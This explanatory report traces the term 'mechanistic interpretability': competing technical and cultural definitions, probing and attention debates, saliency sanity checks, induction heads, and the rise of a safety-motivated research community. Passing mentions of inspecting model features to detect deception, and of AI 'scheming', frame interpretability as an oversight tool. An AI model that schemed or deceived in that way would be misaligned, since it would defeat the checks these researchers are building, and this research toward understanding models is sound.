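# "Mechanistic interpretability" as a marker of community identity

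## Four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability"

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks work by examining their internals. It is part of interpretability, the wider study of what trained models have learned and why they behave as they do. Chris Olah coined the name, which first appeared in public in 2020. People have since used it both for a kind of research and for a group of researchers, many of whom came to the subject out of concern about AI safety. Academics in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, had been studying the insides of language models for years before that group arrived, often with the same tools. So a paper can closely fit the technical description without being what many people call "mechanistic interpretability", and they can also use the name for work that doesn't fit the description.

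Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four meanings of the label, two technical and two cultural. Telling them apart takes a little vocabulary.

### What researchers look at inside a network

A neural network is a long calculation. Text goes in as numbers, passes through a stack of layers and comes out as a prediction. For most language models, the prediction is a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The calculation depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes along the way for a particular input, so they change when the input does.

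At each layer, the model represents each word as a list of activations, often about a thousand long. The list defines a point in a space with that many dimensions. A neuron is a single position in the list. An attention head carries information from one word to another. For each word, it computes how much to draw from each of the other available words, as proportions that add up to one. The transformer, the design behind most modern language models, has many attention heads in every layer.

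A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property, such as part of speech, from a network's activations without changing the network. If the probe can tell nouns from verbs, the activations contain information about that distinction, but the probe alone cannot show whether the network uses it. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a 2019 blog post about one such probe, acknowledges that success shows only that the model encodes the property in a form this probe can extract.

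Saliency maps instead show how much each pixel or word in the input influenced the output, usually using gradients, which measure how much the output would change if the input changed slightly. Most of these methods don't examine what the model computes between input and output.

In a causal intervention, researchers change something inside the network and observe what happens to the output. They can remove an attention head (ablation) or replace an activation with the value it takes on a different input (activation patching). *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives an example about gender bias. After the words "The nurse said that", a language model gave "she" a probability of about 22% and "he" about 3%. With "man" in place of "nurse", "he" rose to about 32% and "she" fell to about 2%. To test whether a given neuron carries some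 of this effect, the researcher leaves "nurse" in the text, sets that one neuron to the value it had for "man", and measures how far the two probabilities move. If they move, the neuron affects the prediction and is not just correlated with gender. Such experiments are unusually clean because a researcher can run the same sentence through the same network as often as needed, with and without the change, whereas a patient in a drug trial either gets the drug or does not, and nobody can observe both outcomes.

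### The four definitions

The *narrow technical* definition of mechanistic interpretability is the search for causal mechanisms inside a network. Saphra and Wiegreffe borrow "causal mechanism" from the theory of causation, where it means a law-like function that turns some variables of a system (the causes) into others (the effects). Research qualifies if it finds mechanisms in the model's intermediate representations that explain at least part of the path from input to output. A study that only compares inputs with outputs does not qualify. Neither does a study that describes the geometry of a model's activations, or reports that some neuron is active on texts about a certain topic, without testing cause and effect. As an example of a qualifying explanation, they describe how a model that has read "ABABA" can use induction heads to predict "B". These attention heads find an earlier "A",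 identify the token that came after it, and raise the probability of that token coming next.

Saphra and Wiegreffe report proposals for a stricter definition, which would reserve "mechanistic interpretability" for explanations of a complete causal pathway from input to output. Explaining induction heads would not be enough, since they are one component of the pathway. A full account would also have to explain how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern, and how it gets from attending to an earlier "B" to predicting "B" as the next token. Most of the early research called mechanistic interpretability would not meet this definition either, and few researchers had adopted it in 2024.

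Ayonrinde and Jaburi proposed another strict definition in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), partly in response to the confusion that Saphra and Wiegreffe had described. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), spells out its four conditions. An explanation must be about the network itself, not the software around it ("model-level"). It must also refer to real entities within the model ("ontic"), yield predictions that a test could refute ("falsifiable"), and trace a continuous chain of causes to the behaviour it explains ("causal-mechanistic"). Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that research that doesn't meet these conditions can still be useful. They are proposing how people should use the term, so their definition is poor evidence of how people do use it.

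The *broad technical* definition includes any research that describes a model's internals, whether weights or activations. A probe counts even without an intervention to support its findings. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace this meaning to the way researchers have usually explained the term, as reverse engineering a trained network to find the algorithms it implements, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. That description doesn't specify which methods are acceptable. Reverse engineering a network requires inspecting its parts, and over time inspection alone came to qualify as mechanistic interpretability. By their account, research under the label rarely mentioned causality by 2024.

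Under the *narrow cultural* definition, mechanistic interpretability is whatever one particular community produces. Saphra and Wiegreffe call it the mechanistic interpretability community. "Safety-based interpretability community" is a clearer name, since its members entered interpretability through networks of people working on AI safety or on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend. To apply this definition to a paper, one has to know who wrote it and how they came to the subject, because the definition doesn't depend on the paper's methods.

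The two groups' methods overlap so much that a technical boundary between them is hard to draw. Saphra and Wiegreffe point to a popular 2022 guide to the field by Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the safety-based community. Nanda offered no strict technical criterion and wrote that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. He classed activation patching as mechanistic interpretability, but not the paper he credited for the technique, a 2022 paper by Meng and colleagues on editing facts stored in a language model. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher, wrote in 2024 that the difference seemed to be mainly one "of the authors' social network".

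Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers by community according to the networks and background of their lead authors, a rule they give in a footnote. A paper belongs to the mechanistic interpretability community if its lead authors entered the field through that community or the alignment community associated with it. It belongs to NLP interpretability if they have close ties to interpretability research at the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for NLP. A paper can therefore count as mechanistic interpretability even if its authors never use the phrase. Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that some papers from the mechanistic interpretability community meet neither technical definition.

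The *broad cultural* definition covers all interpretability research on AI, especially on language models. It emerged as NLP academics began applying the label to their own work, and it makes "mechanistic" nearly redundant.

Three of the definitions are nested. Everything that passes the causal test involves a model's internals, and everything that involves a model's internals is interpretability of some sort. The narrow cultural definition overlaps only partly with the two technical ones, and this partial overlap causes most of the confusion.

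### Five works under each definition

Five papers show where the definitions differ. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies the heads described above. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) looks for grammatical structure in activations. The nurse example comes from the mediation analysis of Vig and colleagues. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces contrast-consistent search, a probe for truth that needs no labelled examples. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to test NLP models by their behaviour alone.

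| Work | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads: Olsson and colleagues | Yes, most clearly in small models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Syntactic probe: Hewitt and Manning | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Causal mediation analysis: Vig and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Contrast-consistent search: Burns and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes, on balance | Yes |
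| Behavioural testing: Ribeiro and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes |

Saphra and Wiegreffe use induction heads to illustrate the narrow technical definition, and they name the paper by Ribeiro and colleagues as one that it excludes. They do not cite contrast-consistent search, so its row is this report's application of their rule.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" comes closest to being a paper that everyone would call mechanistic. Olsson and colleagues were at Anthropic, used the term in their opening paragraph and presented the research as a way to address safety problems. They claimed that induction heads might account for most of a model's in-context learning, meaning its ability to predict later words better because of the words that came before. They knocked out heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times in all, and rated their evidence for this claim "strong, causal" in small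 models built only from attention layers but "medium, correlational" in large models. Under a strict reading of the narrow technical definition, the claim about small models would qualify, but the claim about large models would need more experiments.

The syntactic probe meets only the two broad definitions. Hewitt and Manning found a linear transformation under which the distances between word vectors match the distances between words in a sentence's parse tree, the diagram of its grammar. The finding concerns a model's internals, but it describes how the model represents a sentence and involves no intervention. They published it at NAACL, an ACL conference, two years before the safety-based community turned to language models.

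Vig and colleagues changed individual neurons and attention heads and measured the effect on the output, so their work meets the strict technical definition. They also use the phrase "the mechanisms by which information flows from input to output" in their abstract. But they worked at Salesforce, Harvard, the Technion and Tel Aviv University, and one of the lead authors, Yonatan Belinkov, was a founder of BlackboxNLP, the ACL's annual workshop on interpreting neural networks for language. They belong to the NLP interpretability community and entered the field through it, so their work is not mechanistic interpretability under the narrow cultural definition.

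Contrast-consistent search is the opposite case. Burns and colleagues looked for a direction in a model's activations along which a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. They read the activations but did not alter them, so the method is a probe and fails the causal test, as the syntactic probe does. But the work has clear ties to alignment. Burns and colleagues thank Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes, both alignment researchers, for discussions about its longer-term impact, and Collin Burns held a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research. The paper's keywords at ICLR, a machine learning conference, included "AI alignment" and "AI safety". Most of this evidence concerns Burns, though. Haotian Ye, of Peking University, contributed equally, and none of the evidence shows how Ye came to the subject, which is why the paper counts as alignment work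 only "on balance".

Behavioural testing counts as mechanistic interpretability only under the broadest meaning of the term. NLP researchers have long treated it as a branch of model analysis, which Vig and colleagues, for example, divide into structural and behavioural methods. Some might still hesitate to call it interpretability at all.

### Limits of the scheme

Saphra and Wiegreffe write from one side of the divide they describe. Both come from NLP interpretability, their history of the field includes earlier work by both of them, and they published the paper at BlackboxNLP. They thank Olah and Nanda, who are on the other side, for discussion and feedback, and they credit the newer community with making interpretability popular. But they also accuse that community of reinventing older methods. A reader can accept their definitions and remain undecided about this charge, which needs separate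 evidence for each method.

The rule for assigning authors is partly circular, since one must already know who belongs to the community to say who entered through it. Researchers from computer vision, or from explainability (the older academic field that produces explanations of model decisions), may fit neither of its two groups. Mixed teams are also hard to classify. Saphra and Wiegreffe list a 2024 paper on "sparse feature circuits" by Samuel Marks and colleagues among the work of the mechanistic interpretability community, although Belinkov is one of its authors. Under the rule, only lead authors count, which is workable but discards information. Researchers could instead be classified by how they describe themselves, though this may give different results. In their slides for a talk on the paper, Saphra and Wiegreffe ask audience members to raise their hands if they identify with the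 NLP interpretability community, and then if they identify with the mechanistic one. All sensible tests agree on authors such as Vig and colleagues or the Anthropic team, but people may disagree about how to classify a student who learned probing in an NLP laboratory and then took a safety fellowship.

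## Interpretability research up to 2021 and the coining of the name

By 2020, when the name "mechanistic interpretability" appeared, academics had been looking inside neural networks for years in two largely separate lines of research, one on language and one on images. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), the two lines addressed related questions and sometimes used similar techniques, yet people often treated them as different subjects. The name came from research on images, but within two years the researchers who used it had turned to language models.

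### Language models before the name

Many language models of the mid-2010s were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and update a running summary of it called the hidden state. As early as 1991, Jeffrey Elman had traced how the hidden state of a small recurrent network changed as it read a sentence. Around 2015, researchers began to inspect individual neurons in larger recurrent networks by hand. According to Barez and colleagues, these researchers found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets, negation or line length, although nobody had trained the networks to have them.

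From 2016, NLP researchers published focused analyses of linguistic structure in these networks, mainly in LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a widely used recurrent design. They typically tested whether a probe could recover a word's syntactic category, or the length of the sentence, from the activations of a given layer. By 2019 these studies had identified many kinds of information in activations. Many more people then took up the subject because of transformers, especially BERT, which Google released in 2018. Transformers soon led the rankings on standard NLP tasks, and researchers wanted to know how they worked.

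Saphra and Wiegreffe write that many of these researchers had struggled to find an audience. The first BlackboxNLP workshop took place in November 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any ACL conference. In July 2020 the ACL's annual meeting added a track called "Interpretability and Analysis" to its main programme. By then researchers had also published criticism of the field's own work, and two of the disputes concern methods that the safety-based community later used.

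### Control tasks for probes

A high score from a part-of-speech probe is hard to interpret. The network's activations may represent parts of speech, or the probe may have learned the task from its labelled training examples. If the activations preserve each word's identity, a flexible enough probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, drawn from the same 45 tags as the real part-of-speech task. If "cat" drew the tag for a past-tense verb, every "cat" in the corpus carried that tag, whatever the context. Knowing English grammar doesn't help with this *control task*, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on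 the linguistic task minus its accuracy on the control task. High accuracy is better evidence about the activations when the probe is also selective.

They tried this on ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, using about 40,000 training sentences. The simplest probe was linear, computing a weighted sum of the activations for each possible tag. The others were small neural networks with hidden layers. The table shows percentages, or differences between percentages, for ELMo's first layer.

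| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control-task accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the 1,000-unit probe are almost equally accurate. But the larger probe also got nearly 93% of the random labels right, so its advantage of a tenth of a point may come only from its capacity to memorise. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units removed that advantage but more than tripled its selectivity. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, but it did not reliably help.

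Selectivity was lower on a second task, finding the word that each word in a sentence grammatically depends on. For the control version, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary to always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The 1,000-unit probe scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the random one, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was −0.7.

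Measuring selectivity could also reverse a conclusion about the model. Linear probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), which would suggest that the first layer represents them better. But selectivity was higher at the second layer (31.4 against 26.0), so the first layer may just make each word's identity easier to read.

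Other NLP researchers agreed that probes needed a baseline but disputed this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English, whereas in a control task it always has the same label. The best model for such a task only memorises, and the task looks little like natural language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed measuring how compactly one can encode the labels with the probe's help. Memorising makes the code longer, so researchers don't need to tune the probe for selectivity first.

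*Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced the separate classifier with a prompt to the language model itself. This method got 74.48% of the random part-of-speech labels right, only about 20 points below its score on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, prompting would be the least selective method in the comparison, though the paper's other experiments had indicated the opposite. The paper therefore questioned the assumption that random labels measure only what the probe can do alone. Researchers still use control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of models that reason in steps, reports selectivity for its probes and adapts the random labels to check that a probe isn't merely detecting how far along the chain a state lies.

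### Whether attention weights explain a prediction

The other dispute concerned attention, which recurrent models used before transformers did. In a typical classifier of the time, an LSTM produced a hidden state for each word, an attention layer gave each state a weight, and the model based its prediction on the weighted average. Researchers often coloured the words of a text by their weights and presented the coloured text as an explanation of the prediction.

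In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. If they do, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

In the first test, Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. They used a rank correlation, Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation between weights and gradients was 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on posts about hockey and baseball. For a simpler model that processed each word separately, it was about 0.65 on both. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent layer caused the low correlations. Each hidden state may already contain information from every word in the text before attention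 is applied, so a large weight at one position need not mean that the word there mattered.

For the second test, Jain and Wallace changed only the model's attention weights. In one negative film review the model gave the most weight to "waste", but they found another set of weights that emphasised "was" instead and left the prediction at 0.01, where 0 is fully negative. The high weight on "waste" was therefore not enough to show that the word drove the verdict. Shuffling the weights at random changed this prediction by a median of only 0.006. They then searched systematically for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01, and for many texts they found weights close to the maximum possible difference. In medical records of patients with diabetes, however, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few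 words in those records give the diagnosis away.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. (Sarah Wiegreffe later co-wrote *Mechanistic?*, the source of the four definitions.) They found the correlation results convincing but criticized the altered weights. A model computes its attention weights with a component that is trained with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had removed that component and chosen new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce those weights. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that the attention component might be unlikely to produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one, so finding a second explanation does not refute the first.

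They proposed four tests of their own. The simplest was to fix all the attention weights at the same value and retrain the model. On the hockey and baseball posts, performance hardly changed (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.934 instead of 0.942). Manipulating a model's attention can't show whether attention explains its predictions if the model does as well without it, so they dropped their news and newsgroup datasets from the rest of the study. They also trained eight copies of the model from different random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. It varied a great deal for texts about patients without diabetes, so the altered weights found for those texts are weaker evidence.

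In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the weights would be useful to a different model. They built a simple classifier that looked at each word with no access to its neighbours, and imposed a set of attention weights on it. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
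| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the trained LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple classifier did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights evidently carry some information about which words matter. The adversarial weights in the last row come from the fourth test, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete model to match the original's predictions while making its attention as different as possible from the original's. They succeeded, though the differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had obtained text by text. Except on the anaemia records, the adversarial weights were of little use to the simple classifier.

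Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a model's output depends on the kind of explanation one wants. A *plausible* explanation makes sense to a person, and a *faithful* explanation reflects how the model actually reached its output. They conceded that their adversarial models should worry anyone who treats attention as the only faithful explanation. The two pairs of researchers agreed on more than their papers' titles suggest, including that very different attention can accompany the same predictions in at least some LSTM classifiers.

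It is less clear how far this extends. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) found that adversarial attention was harder to obtain when the model was also trained to predict hidden words. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, but could not produce different attention distributions. The strongest evidence against attention as explanation therefore comes from classification, often with only two possible answers, where many combinations of weights can lead to the same result.

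### Saliency maps in computer vision

Vision researchers had their own tradition of looking inside networks. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus visualised the filters of an image classifier and found that early layers detected edges while deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. Olah continued this work in 2017 with studies of feature visualisation. But according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the dominant method in vision was the saliency map.

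The basic version takes the network's score for a class, such as "bird", and computes its gradient with respect to the image, which gives one number per pixel. If a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. In a deep network, the gradient passes back through many layers and the resulting maps look noisy, so researchers developed variants that looked cleaner. Guided backpropagation, for example, sets negative values to zero on the way back. GradCAM computes the gradient at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels, and Guided GradCAM multiplies the maps from these two methods.

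People often judged these methods by whether the maps looked right, which for a picture of a bird usually meant that the bird stood out. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests and showed that a map can look right without depending on what the network has learned.

In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until nothing it had learned was left. They also randomised single layers while keeping the others intact. A map that explains what the network learned should change as its trained weights are replaced.

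In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of the wrong labels. On new images, it did no better than guessing. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Using medical scans as an example, they argued that if an explanation stays the same after someone assigns the diagnoses at random, it cannot have explained how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

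Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, because their maps stayed essentially the same however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Guided backpropagation also still highlighted plausible parts of the image when the network had been trained on shuffled labels. Integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input gave mixed results. The outline of the bird remained visible in their maps after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the pattern of positive and negative values stopped matching the original almost immediately. Adebayo and colleagues also ran a standard edge detector, which uses no trained model, and its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps.

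*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later argued that the outcome of the randomisation tests depends on the task. If an image contains one object, any method that traces its outline will seem to have found the right evidence. In the paper, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed a modified test on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. This weakens the case against guided backpropagation in particular. Looking at the maps is still a poor way to choose between methods because, as the paper notes, nobody knows what the correct map is.

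### How Olah came to use the name

On 10 March 2020, Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published *Zoom In* in *Distill*, an online journal known for its interactive articles. It was the first essay in the Circuits thread, a series that ran until April 2021. *Zoom In* claimed that neural networks contain meaningful features, that the weights connect these features into circuits people can understand, and that similar features and circuits appear in different models. The evidence came from image classifiers. The examples listed in Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a short review of the essay, include neurons that detect curves and neurons that detect a dog's head at any angle.

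The essay's stated aim was to understand "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights". Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Olah has since confirmed more than once that he coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency methods. The statements they cite date from 2024, so they are recollections, but they fit the essay's wording. A saliency map marks pixels in a single image, while a circuit is a claim about weights, which are the same for every image. The sanity checks had shown that some popular maps barely depended on the weights, so a name that emphasized weights was clearly useful in vision research.

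The name originated in computer vision, not NLP. It first distinguished two kinds of vision research and only later came to distinguish groups of people. The original distinction has since faded, because researchers who call their work mechanistic now use gradient-based attribution too.

NLP researchers had already used a similar word. In his 2018 MIT doctoral thesis on language representations in translation and speech recognition models, Yonatan Belinkov used "mechanisms" to mean a network's internal algorithms. This usage goes back to the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished between the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. The thesis is a precedent for both the idea and the word, though Belinkov did not use the word to name a field.

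A vision researcher could easily have missed such work. Saphra examined the papers at ICML 2020, one of the main machine learning conferences, and found that over three times as many cited CVPR, the leading vision conference, as cited any ACL conference. Machine learning researchers at the time treated results on images as central and language as an application. Her count describes the field as a whole and cannot show what Olah's group had read, but it makes ignorance of the ACL literature a more plausible explanation than deliberate neglect, at least for 2020.

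### The move to language models

Several researchers behind the Circuits thread moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and in December 2021 they began a successor about language, the Transformer Circuits thread. The thread's summary, reproduced in a forum post about the launch, *Transformer Circuits*, credited the *Distill* series as its inspiration. The opening paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), gave what Saphra and Wiegreffe call the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability: "attempting to reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by Transformers". The paper also made the comparison with recovering source code from a compiled program.

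Elhage and colleagues worked mostly with very small transformers made up almost entirely of attention layers. In their description, each word has a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads from this list and adds its results to it. An attention head in a later layer can therefore use the results of a head in an earlier layer. They also split each head's computation into two parts, one that determines which earlier words the head attends to and one that determines what it copies from them.

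Induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues described in a March 2022 report, show why this matters. In the earlier example, where the model has read "ABABA" and has to predict the next token, two heads in different layers produce the answer together.

1. The head in the earlier layer attends from each token to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward. After this step, the activations at each "B" contain the information that an "A" came before.
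2. The head in the later layer starts from the final "A" and looks for earlier positions whose activations record a preceding "A". Both "B"s match.
3. The later head copies the identity of the tokens it has found and raises the probability of "B" as the next token.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs the model never saw together in training, because it depends only on one token having followed the other earlier in the text. It requires at least two attention layers because the second step uses information produced by the first.

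NLP researchers had studied attention heads before the work on induction heads. In 2019 some reported correlational and causal links between attention and syntax in transformers, and others had catalogued heads with predictable patterns. These studies mostly described heads one at a time. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who readily point out precedents elsewhere, credit the research on induction heads with going further, because it explained how pairs of heads interact. Viewed alone, the earlier head in the "ABABA" example only attends to the previous token, and the later head attends to a "B" for no apparent reason. The behaviour makes sense only if one knows what information the earlier head passes to the later one.

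This kind of account also addresses part of Jain and Wallace's objection that a weight at some position does not reveal what information the model takes from there. In the induction account, the weight on "B" is one step among several, and researchers can test the whole sequence by removing either head. Later circuit researchers have still sometimes presented attention patterns as maps of the important words, much as NLP researchers did before 2019, though they have more often supported them with causal experiments.

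NLP interpretability researchers found the new results exciting. But they had rarely relied on saliency maps, so Olah's approach seemed less distinctive to them than it had in vision, where it contrasted with those maps. They already studied attention, probed hidden states and intervened on individual neurons. Saphra and Wiegreffe regard the goals and methods introduced under the new name as a direct continuation of that work.

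## How a separate community formed around the name, 2021–2023

Saphra and Wiegreffe point to the newcomers' backgrounds to explain why a second community formed. The methods alone can't explain it, because NLP researchers already knew most of the ones that the newcomers applied to language models. The newcomers came from outside NLP, and some came from outside machine learning. Many had accepted the argument that language models could threaten human survival, and that understanding the models more deeply would reduce the danger.

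These newcomers learned from the same few tutorials, talked in the same online groups and, like their teachers, called their work "mechanistic interpretability". The term soon described them as well as their methods. At first the group was small enough for a few teachers to shape it. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, wrote that the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years.

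### Routes into the community

Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS) as a key entry point, from 2021 on, for people outside machine learning. MATS pairs people early in their careers with mentors who supervise their research projects. In its fourth round, in the summer of 2023, 15 mentors took on 60 scholars. Almost nine in ten of the scholars had at least a bachelor's degree, but the program did not require a doctorate or a place at a university laboratory. Nanda mentored scholars in mechanistic interpretability. Those who hoped to work with him in the winter of 2023–24 first spent a month on a remote curriculum that ended in a short research sprint, whose results helped decide who could continue.

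People could also start alone, largely because of Nanda, who had worked with Olah at Anthropic. By February 2023, when the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023) interviewed him, he was doing independent research and producing resources to help the field grow. These resources included a glossary, a reading list, a list of 200 open problems, and TransformerLens, a software library for loading open models such as GPT-2 and changing their activations. He also trained a set of tiny language models for people to practise on.

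Much of this material aimed to make the subject less intimidating. In *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, Nanda and Smith told readers that most people "wildly overestimate the actual core skills required". Nanda wrote the *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* for a weekend hackathon run by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation. He told participants to watch his video about transformers, skim a TransformerLens demonstration, copy it into a free online notebook and pick a problem. He hoped they might do something useful by the end of the weekend.

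Until mid-2023, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, researchers shared most of their findings on blogs and on two forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. LessWrong is a general forum where people have long discussed AI risk, and the Alignment Forum is a related site for alignment research. Researchers also talked in a Discord reading group, in a Slack workspace and at invitation-only workshops. They rarely submitted papers to academic venues, and some members of the alignment community argued against publishing at all. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), Bereska and Gavves still found the most accessible introductions scattered across blog posts and lists.

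An NLP researcher who followed the ACL conferences would have seen little of this. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that the newcomers may have taken the academics' absence from the forums as a lack of interest, when many academics didn't know the community existed. This is plausible, though they offer no survey of either group to support it.

### Catastrophic risk as a motive, and the money behind it

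In his 2022 *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda described two hopes for how studying a model's internals, such as its attention heads, could help prevent catastrophe. Under "enumerative safety", researchers who understood every feature inside a model could check them all for undesirable behaviour such as deception. Under "microscope AI", people would avoid the dangers of using a superhuman model by reverse engineering it, learning what it had discovered about the world, and applying the knowledge themselves. Nanda called the first idea ambitious and doubted that the second was practical.

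Enumerative safety requires a complete list of a model's features, because any feature that researchers failed to understand could be dangerous. This helps explain why the community valued full explanations of small behaviours over partial explanations of many. Bereska and Gavves also link completeness to safety, writing that mechanistic interpretability differs from other work on model internals mainly in its ambition to reverse engineer models comprehensively and its strong motivation from AI safety.

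Even the most active members had motives besides safety. Nanda told AXRP that he did the work partly because it was fun and partly because of the prospect of human-level AI. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit both communities with scientific curiosity and a sense of social responsibility.

Academics also contributed to the distance between the groups, because many distrusted people who worried about existential risk. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, the machine learning professor David Krueger recalls that until recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Saphra compares their suspicion to how one feels about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". The article describes a "parallel universe" in which young researchers could get training and funding and publish their work without going through a university.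 Some also thought they had little time, and spending months on a paper looks like a poor use of it if human-level AI might arrive within two years.

Philanthropic money helped to fund the separate community. Public funding agencies in the United States had little interest in alignment research, so most organisations turned to donors, many with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that charities linked to the movement distributed millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. Open Philanthropy recommended three grants totalling $1,538,000 for the third MATS cohort. It later recommended another $245,000, through the AI safety company Conjecture, for an extension in London.

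Those two sums covered the whole programme, and interpretability was only one of the subjects that MATS mentors taught. The money let people without an academic post do research full time. They needed it less for learning the subject, since the tutorials were free and a beginner could run the experiments in a web browser on a borrowed processor.

### What Nanda wrote about the boundary

Nanda wrote the explainer because the field's jargon was scattered across papers not meant as introductions. He suggested that readers search the web or the Alignment Forum for any missing terms. He hoped that newcomers would read the explainer from the top as an overview of the field and that it would become the standard reference, so where he drew the field's boundary mattered more than one researcher's opinion normally would.

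Nanda began with the usual description of the field as reverse engineering. *What did "scheming" and "mech interp" mean pre-2023?*, a forum post for newcomers to AI safety, gives this as the meaning to expect in older texts. In a later section on the broader field, Nanda compared mechanistic interpretability with neighbouring fields. He warned readers that he was biased and knew his own field much better than the others.

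He contrasted his field most clearly with what he called black-box interpretability, which treats the model as a function from inputs to outputs and includes saliency maps. He also distinguished it from explainability, where explanations can be judged more by whether they are useful to a person than by whether they are true to the model's computation, though he said the two standards are obviously correlated.

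Nanda drew a much weaker contrast with other research on model internals. He wrote that mechanistic interpretability was arguably a sub-field of this "white-box" research. He thought his colleagues more often tried to fully understand a particular model and task, but he called this description fuzzy and "far from universal". NLP researchers who used probes and interventions also did white-box research, so he drew no firm line in his overview between them and his own community.

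Nanda then gave the reasons that Saphra and Wiegreffe later quoted. He said the field was young and still working out its definition, boundaries and goals. It mostly felt distinct to him in its culture, its research taste (which results and directions people found exciting), and "the kinds of evidence people most care about". Saphra and Wiegreffe's word for the last of these is "epistemics". Nanda said he was trying to "articulate these vibes".

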